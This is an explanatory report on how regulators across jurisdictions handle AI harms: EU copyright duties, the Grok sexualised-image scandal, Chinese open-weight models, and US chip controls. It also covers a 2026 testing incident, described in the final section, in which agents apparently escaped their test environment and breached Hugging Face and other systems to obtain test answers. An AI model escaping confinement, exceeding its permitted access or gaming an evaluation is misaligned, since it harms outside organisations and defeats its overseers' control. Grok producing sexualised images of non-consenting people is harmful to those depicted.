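The legal basis for this reach is open to dispute. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a developer could argue that this law does not cover copying in California, so there is nothing to comply with. Only the preamble expressly addresses foreign training, and a preamble cannot create a duty that is absent from a law's articles. The AI Office could answer that Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs and that the Act covers providers outside the EU, so the developer's reading would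 defeat much of the rule's purpose. The AI Office's reading seems better, but no court has confirmed it. Szpunar's opinion addresses the related question of whether EU copyright can protect against training outside the EU, but its views there are provisional and concern matters the Court may not need to decide.

Another obstacle is proving that a developer trained on a particular work. The public summary of training data has to list only the largest sources, including the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, or fewer for small companies, so a poet's personal website would probably not appear. The preamble also says that the AI Office should check whether a provider meets its duties without assessing the training data work by work. The Office can therefore punish a developer that has no credible policy or systematically ignores opt-outs, but it is unlikely to establish whether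 the developer trained on a particular poem.

Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice promise to obey robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls, to avoid known piracy sites when crawling, and to give copyright owners a contact for complaints. These promises concern future crawling more than past training, and the Act does not entitle a publisher to damages if a company breaks them. The publisher would have to bring its own copyright claim. If the training took place in California, it would probably have to sue in an American court and contest a fair use defense.

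## Grok's sexualised images: many regulators acting at once

Lawsuits over training data are slow partly because judges disagree about what copyright law forbids. In January 2026, regulators in many countries faced a case where the law was much clearer. People on the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot within days. The British and EU investigations, which could lead to very large fines, were still open in December.

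### What happened and how many images there were

Grok is developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, which belongs to the same group as X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit almost any posted picture by sending Grok a short instruction. Many users asked Grok to show people in bikinis or transparent underwear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes images showing children undressed, in sexual positions or being hurt.

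The most cited estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted them with the help of AI. About 65% were sexualised, which implies some 3 million in 11 days. In the sample, 101 sexualised images appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 across all the images. The New York Times used a narrower definition and counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

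Vergnolle presents 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but the method does not support that claim. The sample contained only 101 examples, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also judged age by appearance, and some of these images may not meet the criminal definition. It did not look at users' instructions, so it could not say how many of the 3 million images showed a real person who had not consented. The totals are still very large for a feature that was about two weeks old.

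### Which laws covered Grok

People could address Grok's account on X, which replied publicly, or use an assistant built into X, which replied privately. They could also use a separate Grok app and website. These differences matter because most of the rules regulators relied on were written for platforms where people share things with each other.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and places the heaviest duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, the case against X rests on Articles 34 and 35, which require these large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. They must also send the Commission a separate risk report before launching a feature with a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission's *Commission investigates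 Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the missing report on Grok among the matters under investigation.

X had published three annual risk reports by then, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, although X could argue that it is a separate service from another company.

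Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also focuses on services where users see each other's content. Providers must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate X on this basis. But Digital Policy Alert reports that on 3 February 2026 Ofcom decided xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that a chatbot one person uses alone may fall outside the Act unless it searches the web or produces pornography. An image made in the separate app therefore came under Ofcom's jurisdiction mainly when it reached X.

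Data protection law has no such gap, because editing a photograph of an identifiable person uses personal data even if nobody else sees the result. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how European regulators came to treat Grok's output as potentially unlawful data processing as well as harmful content. The Irish regulator leads for the EU because X's European company is in Dublin. It is examining whether X had a legal basis for the processing, whether it built in safeguards, and whether it assessed the effect on privacy beforehand.

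| Authority and first formal step in 2026 | Legal basis | Maximum sanction | First measure with practical effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, 10 January | Ministerial rules of 2020 on online services | Blocking | Block on Grok, same day | Block lifted on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia, notices on 3 and 8 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Blocking and prosecution | Block on Grok, 11 January | Block lifted on 23 January |
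| Ofcom, 12 January | Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, and court-ordered blocking | X corrected its age checks, announced in October | Open, limited to illegal content and complaints |
| European Commission, 26 January | DSA | 6% of worldwide turnover | Order to keep documents about Grok, 8 January | Open, no decision |
| UK and Irish privacy regulators, 3 and 17 February | UK GDPR and GDPR | £17.5 million or €20 million, or 4% of turnover if higher | None reported | No decision reported |
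| Paris prosecutor, January, extending an older inquiry | Criminal law on sexual deepfakes and images of children | Seven years in prison for distributing sexual images of children online | Search of X's Paris office, 3 February | No trial reported |
| California's attorney general, 14 January, followed by other states | State laws on deepfakes and unfair business practices | Civil penalties for each violation, and court orders | Letter demanding that xAI stop, 16 January | No final result reported |

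### What the company changed, and under whose pressure

X at first blamed its users and left Grok unchanged. In a statement in early January, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

X made its first product change on 9 January, when it stopped non-paying users worldwide from requesting images through Grok's public account. The separate app still made images for free. A week earlier, India had given X 72 hours to act, and on 8 January the Commission had ordered it to preserve documents. Ofcom had set 9 January as the deadline for an explanation, so British pressure is the most likely cause of the timing. The change reduced the number of people who could make the images, but the British government objected that it turned an unlawful service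 into a paid one.

On 14 January X announced two more changes. It stopped Grok's public account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothes, for all users worldwide. It also stopped users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". xAI promised a similar geographical limit in the separate app.

By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, Ofcom had opened its investigation, and Britain had announced that it would bring into force a new offence of creating such images. California's attorney general had announced an inquiry earlier the same day. Nobody outside the company can say with confidence how much each of these contributed to the change. The part that applied only in some countries looks like a response to the authorities there, since it follows each country's laws. On the morning of the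 announcement Keir Starmer, the prime minister, told Parliament that X was acting to comply fully with British law. The worldwide part is harder to attribute to any one foreign government. It fits pressure from California, where xAI had its headquarters, and from the American senators who had asked Apple and Google to remove both apps from their stores, as well as bad publicity, which was also worldwide.

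The blocks more visibly affected what the company promised afterwards. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X introduced further safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February after X set out its measures in writing, but reserved the right to block Grok again. The Philippines blocked Grok in mid-January and lifted the block within a week after similar assurances.

The first change Ofcom announced from its investigation came after nine months and had little to do with Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) reports that accounts without a verified age could still open some pornographic posts under certain conditions, and that X fixed this immediately when told.

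### Whether the changes worked

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok by giving it photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, just after the new limits, and with 29 of 43 in late January. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

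The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but the two sets of requests were small and not identical, so the fall may not reflect a real improvement. The refusals by other chatbots are stronger evidence, because they show that adequate filters already existed. Grok's public account, where everyone could see the results, did produce far fewer such images after 14 January. However, BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) cites a Politico report that the company's changes did not cover people using the built-in assistant.

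IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found explicit fake images of prominent women still hosted on Grok's own site, and that xAI removed the links WIRED had found. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) still cited the Reuters finding about people who had not consented.

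### Why a block takes days and a fine takes years

A government can block a website even if it has no power over the company that runs it. When a user opens Grok's site, their phone first looks up the site's numerical address on a name server, usually run by their internet provider. The government orders providers to withhold that address. The providers have offices, staff and licences in the country, so they obey, and the state enforces its rule entirely within its own territory.

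The Indonesian and Malaysian authorities could also give these orders without first proving a breach to a court. Ofcom, by contrast, must gather evidence, issue a provisional notice, let X reply and reach a final decision that can survive an appeal before it can fine X. In February and March it used its own accounts and devices to test how X and Grok behaved, according to Digital Policy Alert. By mid-October it had dropped the parts of the case about children's access to pornography in order to move faster, but had still not issued a provisional notice.

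Companies can slow these steps down. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three platforms challenged Ofcom's requests for content moderation data in court but failed to show that the burden was disproportionate. Under the DSA, the company may read the Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings before any decision. The Commission opened a case against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 but did not issue preliminary findings until 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). At that pace, the Grok case would reach preliminary findings in September 2028.

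Both regulators can act faster if certain conditions are met. The Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious harm. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it. The court must find that the order is proportionate and would prevent significant harm to people in Britain. X had already restricted the public account when the Commission opened its case, which weakened the argument for urgency.

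A country with few paying users can still get the company to respond, because a filter for one country costs little, while a block ends all the company's business there and may encourage larger countries to do the same. Brazil showed in 2024 that blocking works against X even when Musk objects strongly. Its Supreme Court blocked the whole network for over five weeks, until X appointed a legal representative, suspended the disputed accounts and paid about 28 million reais in fines.

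A block on Grok takes effect quickly, but it also stops people from using it to translate a letter or write code. Brazil's block cut millions of people off from a network they used for news, and the court threatened to fine anyone who got round it 50,000 reais a day. Determined users can usually get round a block by changing a setting or using a virtual private network, so it mostly affects people who were not trying to misuse the service.

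Blocks are also imprecise. An internet provider can see that someone is connecting to X, but encryption hides whether they are reading the news or sending Grok a photograph. Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok's own site, but to stop the Grok account inside X, which had caused most of the harm, they had to block all of X or get the company's cooperation.

The legal powers that allow quick blocking can be dangerous in other cases. Indonesia's rules also prohibit content that disturbs the public or public order, and a ministry could apply that ban to its critics. Ofcom needs a judge's approval to block a service, which delays help for people shown in fake images but also prevents a minister from switching off a network during an election.

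### The American reaction to foreign online safety rules

The US government already opposed European platform rules before the Grok case began. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA, for using misleading verification badges, withholding data about advertising, and denying researchers access to data. American officials called the fine an attack on free speech. X nevertheless prepared a plan to correct violations of the DSA, and the Commission approved it in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The plan probably concerned the December decision, since the Commission had not yet reached a decision in the Grok case.

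On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States under a policy on foreigners it considers responsible for censoring Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the DSA, and Imran Ahmed, the head of the group that soon afterwards estimated the number of Grok images. Ahmed, who is British, lives legally in the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him. Visa bans make it riskier for individuals to write or enforce laws like the DSA, or to do the research that regulators use, though they do not change what the DSA requires of X.

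In August 2025 the head of the Federal Trade Commission warned more than a dozen technology firms that they might be deceiving American consumers if they censored Americans to comply with the DSA or the Online Safety Act. Companies that take the warning seriously have a reason to apply foreign rules only to foreign users, as X's country-by-country limit on Grok does.

A 2026 Wyoming bill, the GRANITE Act, would let people and companies sue foreign governments that try to enforce censorship rules against speech protected in the United States. American courts already decline to collect foreign fines, as in the Clearview case, so a provision telling state courts to ignore them would add little. Congress also passed a law in 2010 that stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. The right to sue would be new, but a federal statute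 decides when foreign states are immune from suit in American courts, and a state legislature cannot change it.

A lawsuit by the online forum 4chan is now testing that immunity. Ofcom opened an investigation into 4chan in June 2025 and later fined it £20,000, plus a daily penalty, for ignoring requests for information. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They asked the court to declare that Ofcom's demands have no force in the United States and violate the Constitution. Ofcom's main defence is that it is part of a foreign state and therefore immune.

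Even if 4chan won completely, Ofcom could still seek to have the forum blocked in Britain. A win would matter more to small sites with no staff or money in Britain than to X, which has offices and advertisers there.

### The free-speech argument and its limits

Musk said that the British government wanted an excuse for censorship. A more serious version of this objection is that people can end up governed by a legislature they did not elect, as with California's AI rules. If an American company removes content everywhere to avoid a British fine, British law limits what Texans can see. The risk of a large fine also encourages companies to remove lawful material that looks risky, such as a satirical picture of a politician. Blocking an entire network cuts off millions of people because of what a few of them did.

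Ofcom addresses part of this by asking platforms only to protect people in Britain. When it opened the case, it noted that platforms can do this while letting users elsewhere keep seeing the same content (statement reproduced in NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*). X accepted this approach on another subject in May 2026, when it agreed to withhold certain accounts linked to banned terrorist organisations from users in Britain (Ofcom, 2026).

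The free-speech argument is also weaker for Grok's images than for most online content. Sexual images of real children are illegal in the United States too. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU has no such fixed deadline (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026, *Targeted and Ignored*), so the American rule is stricter than the DSA on this point.

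The disagreement is about images at the edge of these definitions, such as an adult in a bikini, and about whether a tool's maker is responsible for what users do with it. xAI has also contested that responsibility in the United States, in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban. The free-speech side has a better argument in the 4chan case, where a regulator made demands of a forum with no presence in Britain, than it does in Grok's.

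### What the EU ban on nudification tools adds

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may not sell such systems or put them into service in the EU, and nobody may use them for that purpose. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* lists a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The percentage is slightly higher than the DSA's, and the maximum fine is much higher than the AI Act's limit for other breaches by model providers. People can complain to the authorities or go straight to court.

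The law distinguishes tools built to make such images from general tools that people misuse. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to make such images, or if the system's design makes them foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* lists measures that the law's preamble mentions, including filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and checking both requests and results.

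Grok as it worked in early January would probably have failed this test, since it readily produced sexualised images on request and other chatbots did not. The ban also applies to the separate app and the private assistant, whether or not anyone shares the images, so it covers what Ofcom could not. It does not depend on a platform's risk reports.

But many of the images in the January estimates may fall outside the ban, which covers realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. A picture altered to put a clothed woman in an ordinary bikini is humiliating and might be unlawful under other rules, but it may show neither. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

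The AI Office alone is responsible for Grok on X, because Grok is built into a very large platform. National authorities deal with most small sites that use someone else's model, and those sites are the harder problem. Shultz and colleagues found that 46 women in the European Parliament, about one in six, appeared in or were associated with sexual deepfakes online, and that most of the harm occurred on small, often offshore sites.

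On the day the ban began, nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still open to users in the EU, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, over 6 million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but it is informative that the only site that appeared to be down was governed by the law of an EU member state, Estonia.

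For the others, European authorities will have to rely on companies they can reach. On the first day the Commission used the DSA to ask Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks. Shultz and colleagues want similar duties for payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register domain names. A site that loses its payments and its place in search results may remain online, but making money from Europeans will be much harder.

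## Chinese open-weight models: rules after a model has been downloaded

Regulators who objected to Grok's images could deal with a company that had offices in Dublin and London. DeepSeek, a developer in the Chinese city of Hangzhou, has no office in the EU. In January 2025 it released its R1 model as a free chatbot, available through an app and a website, which ran on DeepSeek's own servers. It also released the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell them. European regulators soon acted against the chatbot, but their measures did not affect copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

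### Italy's order and DeepSeek's reply

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, whether it stored the data in China and what it used to train its models. DeepSeek had 20 days to answer but replied the next day. According to the Garante's subsequent order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek said it had not entered the Italian market, had no plans to and had removed its app from the Italian app stores. It also said the GDPR did not apply to it.

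The Garante confirmed that the app was gone, but found that the website still worked in Italy and registered users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was offering a service to people in Italy. This is a ground for applying the GDPR, and it is easier to prove than the monitoring at issue in the Clearview case. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It also found that the company had failed to cooperate properly, explain its use of data or appoint a representative in the EU.

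The order had little practical effect, since DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app and the Garante could not switch off a website in China. But DeepSeek later cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company made binding promises to warn Italian users more clearly that its chatbot can give false answers. Its willingness to negotiate suggests that it had an interest in Italian users.

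### Germany's request to the app stores

Having no European office is also a disadvantage for the developer, because it can then face every EU privacy regulator separately, including those of the German states. A company established in the EU normally deals with one lead regulator, as X does with the Irish one.

On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection regulator asked DeepSeek to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or remove its app from the German stores. Under the GDPR, personal data may normally leave the EU only if they keep an equivalent level of protection. The EU has not recognised China's law as adequate, so DeepSeek needed its own safeguards. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found DeepSeek's evidence unconvincing because Chinese authorities have extensive access to data held by Chinese companies and users have no effective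 remedy there.

DeepSeek did not comply. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that the regulator did not fine the company because it could not have enforced a fine in China. Instead, on 27 June it reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. Anyone can send such a notice. The recipient must examine it and decide whether it agrees, but a platform that ignores clearly illegal content risks losing its protection from liability.

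This use of Article 16 is open to criticism. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should judge complex privacy disputes, and warns that an app might become illegal in one EU country but remain acceptable in another. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, records that Apple and Google both refused to block DeepSeek's app. The regulator planned to complain through the stores' own procedures and might then try an out-of-court settlement body. Berlin achieved less than Indonesia did with Grok because it asked intermediaries to act, whereas Indonesia could order them to.

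South Korea had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025, though Fortune (2025) reported that the app still worked for people who already had it. The app returned to the stores in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. DeepSeek had appointed a local agent in South Korea and chose to cooperate, which probably mattered more than any difference between Korean and European law.

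### What the weights leave behind and what they carry

If a clinic in Berlin runs R1 on its own server, nothing its patients type goes to China, and the regulator's main objection no longer applies. The same is true when a customer uses a copy hosted in a European data centre run by Microsoft or Amazon. Both companies began offering R1 within about ten days of its release.

The Berlin regulator notes in its annual report that removing someone's personal data from published model weights may require deleting every copy. DeepSeek does not know who has copies of its models, so it could not carry out an order to delete them all, even if it cooperated fully.

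Users can also remove a developer's safeguards. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) estimates that removing them from the newest model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A government that persuaded Zhipu to add better safeguards would therefore protect people only from users who leave them in place.

### Who is still within reach

Authorities can still act against the companies that pass the weights on or put them to work.

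| Who handles the weights | What an authority can demand | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting site, such as Hugging Face | Remove the file or block local downloads | Copies on other sites and private machines |
| Cloud firm | Stop offering the model to local customers | Customers who install the file themselves |
| Company that fine-tunes the model | Test and document its changes | Flaws from the original training that its tests miss |
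| Deployer, such as a clinic or shop | Protect users' data, replace the model, pay for harm | Private users and criminals |

Suppose a French pharmacy's app running on downloaded DeepSeek weights gave the user in Lyon the wrong dose of heart medicine. New EU product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. The app's maker would be liable for a defect even if it came from a free component. The rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so DeepSeek might owe nothing, though it could be hard to show that the release was non-commercial when DeepSeek promotes its own paid service. The exemption would hardly affect the user, who could claim from the app's maker, which is in France and can pay.

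Wang and colleagues point out that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer may know nothing about the fine-tuning. They recommend regulating the whole chain of companies behind a particular use. This should work well for medical advice or hiring, where an identifiable business serves the public. It would offer much less protection against someone who downloads a model to plan a cyberattack, because there is no business to inspect.

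### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The AI Act partially exempts developers of open models that meet two conditions. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely, and the developer must publish the weights together with information about the model's structure and use. These developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

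Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a downloadable model does not count as open source if its licence bans commercial use or requires very large users to obtain separate permission. This may soon matter for Chinese developers. The US House Homeland Security Committee reports that some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek's published figures for V3, the model on which it built R1, allow a rough check against the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the total is:

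6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a third of the threshold, and the further training that produced R1 added comparatively little, so V3 and R1 would probably keep the exemption. But the Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities. According to the House report, the US standards agency NIST judged Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations. A finding like that could support classification even if the model's training stayed below the threshold.

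A separate exemption covers open-source AI systems, the finished products built around models. It does not apply to banned or high-risk uses, or to systems that must tell people they are dealing with AI. An employer that used a free model to sort job applications would still have to follow the postponed high-risk rules once they take effect.

A developer can try to avoid the EU AI Act by excluding the EU in its model's licence, as Tencent has done. If another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. The AI Office can enforce the provider's duties against that company, but the company may be unable to get the information it needs to meet them.

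### What China requires at home

China controls what chatbots may say more closely than the EU does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that incites subversion of the state or undermines national unity, among other things. Providers must use lawful sources of training data and act on illegal output. A service offered to the public that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. For this assessment, a 2024 technical standard specifies that a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

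These measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service there, so a chatbot available only in Nigeria or France is not covered. A developer based in China is still subject to other Chinese laws, including those on data security and exports.

China's content rules can still affect users abroad if a developer trains one model for China and for foreign markets. Open weights let users undo this regulatory spillover by retraining the model. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 in February 2025 because the original avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, and then published the new version.

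China also has power over what its developers publish next. The House report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks the most powerful ones are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Beijing could stop DeepSeek from releasing a new model, but neither Beijing nor the Garante could recall R1 from a server in Berlin.

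### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China published the results of a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples.

*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. It also reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A ban on doing business with Alibaba would therefore not affect Airbnb's assistant. In the parts it reviewed, Bot Mutiny found no accusation that any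 of the companies had broken the law.

The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from Huawei, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. The chairmen argue that a model would be harder to remove, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

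Their remedies mostly target users within American jurisdiction. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports several of the 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a list of the AI components in each product. Another would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The government could enforce that ban fairly easily on contractors, because they risk losing their contracts. None of the recommendations is binding yet, and both chairmen belong to the party that loses control of the House in January 2027.

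The case for a wider ban is less convincing. Running a model on American servers already keeps customers' data out of China. The remaining risk is that a model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, which is a reasonable worry for a power grid but a weak one for a tool that summarises complaints about holiday flats. By the report's own findings, the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies want. The report also cites breaches at South Korean banks in which an attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, but banning American businesses from using such models would not have stopped that attacker.

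### Control through chips

The United States has more influence over Chinese developers through the chips they need. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the Commerce Department's export bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could therefore rent the same chip in a Malaysian data centre.

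A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. BIS (2026), the export bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies worldwide and also covers chips that a data centre already owns if they change hands or are put to a new use. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

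The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or 15,832 units, so the limit equals about 758 H100s. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same processing performance, for a total of about 2.79 million chip-hours. That is 57 days for the full cluster, but 153 days for 758 chips. A small company can still rent what it needs under this limit, while a leading developer would have to work much more slowly or find chips elsewhere.

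A Chinese company might spread its work over several unconnected data centres, each below the limit. That could work for answering users' questions, which machines can do independently. It would work poorly for training a large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, and the rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one.

The rule works even if no American court has power over a developer in Hangzhou. The operator in Malaysia wants to keep buying Nvidia chips, so it has a strong reason to check who its customers are and turn some away. Regulators in Berlin tried something similar with the app stores, but had nothing to withhold from Apple or Google if they refused.

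The American government can use chip controls to limit how much computing a developer gets, but not to make a chatbot protect privacy or give safer medical advice. The rule also does not affect weights that are already public, or data centres in China that use Chinese chips. It formally repealed an earlier control on exporting model weights. The government had never enforced that control, which exempted published weights anyway.

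### Rules that add up and rules that conflict

Most of the rules a global developer faces are cumulative, so it can obey all of them, though doing so is a burden. In a Canadian example from Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, a diagnostic tool in an Ontario hospital may need to satisfy federal rules on medical devices, federal privacy law and Ontario's rules for public bodies. Etemad's company offers a framework for handling these overlaps, so it has an interest in stressing the burden. But even in Etemad's example, the hospital can complete each assessment without breaking another rule.

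In a true conflict, obeying one authority means disobeying another. DeepSeek comes close to such a conflict when it stores European data in China, because Chinese law requires companies to assist security agencies and the GDPR requires protection against excessive official access. The company could avoid the conflict by keeping the data elsewhere, where its Chinese staff cannot access it, or by leaving Europe. In May 2025, Ireland's regulator fined TikTok, which has an Irish subsidiary that can pay, €530 million over similar access from China.

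OpenAI faced a more direct conflict that month, when an American judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, even when users asked for deletion or privacy laws required it. OpenAI complied while it challenged the order. Its duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025. The GDPR allows companies to keep data needed for legal claims, so a European court might have found no conflict. No regulator is known to have penalised OpenAI. Still, OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco, had to follow the American order first and argue about European law afterwards.

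Governments sometimes deliberately create true conflicts by passing blocking statutes, which forbid people to obey certain foreign rules. France has long restricted the supply of evidence for foreign lawsuits, but in 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American courts could order a French company to produce it anyway. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If this ban covers privacy regulators, DeepSeek might need Beijing's permission to answer a detailed request from Italy's regulator, the Garante.

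The new chip rule could produce a sharper conflict. Another Chinese law from 2021 bars companies from helping carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese firms, and it lets those firms sue companies that do. A cloud company with business in China could lose its supply of chips if it kept serving a Chinese developer and face a lawsuit in China if it stopped. No such suit over AI computing is publicly known, but companies have faced conflicting legal demands of this kind before. In 1982 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to deliver equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, although the US government had forbidden the delivery.

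## The Hugging Face break-in: an incident during testing

A model can also cause harm before its developer releases it, when many of the rules described so far do not yet apply. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could hack. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, to get the test answers. Apparently nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

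### What happened and where

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The agents also entered other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

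OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so California and the federal government are its home authorities. Hugging Face is an American company based in New York, with a large office in Paris and users around the world. Public reports do not make clear where the breached servers were, but the incident affected some customers in the EU. Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

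Any of these places could claim jurisdiction because of the harm. But many AI rules apply only once a developer sells or releases a model. Legislators wanted to avoid restricting research and assumed that a model still in the laboratory could do little damage outside it.

### Whether the EU AI Act covers the test

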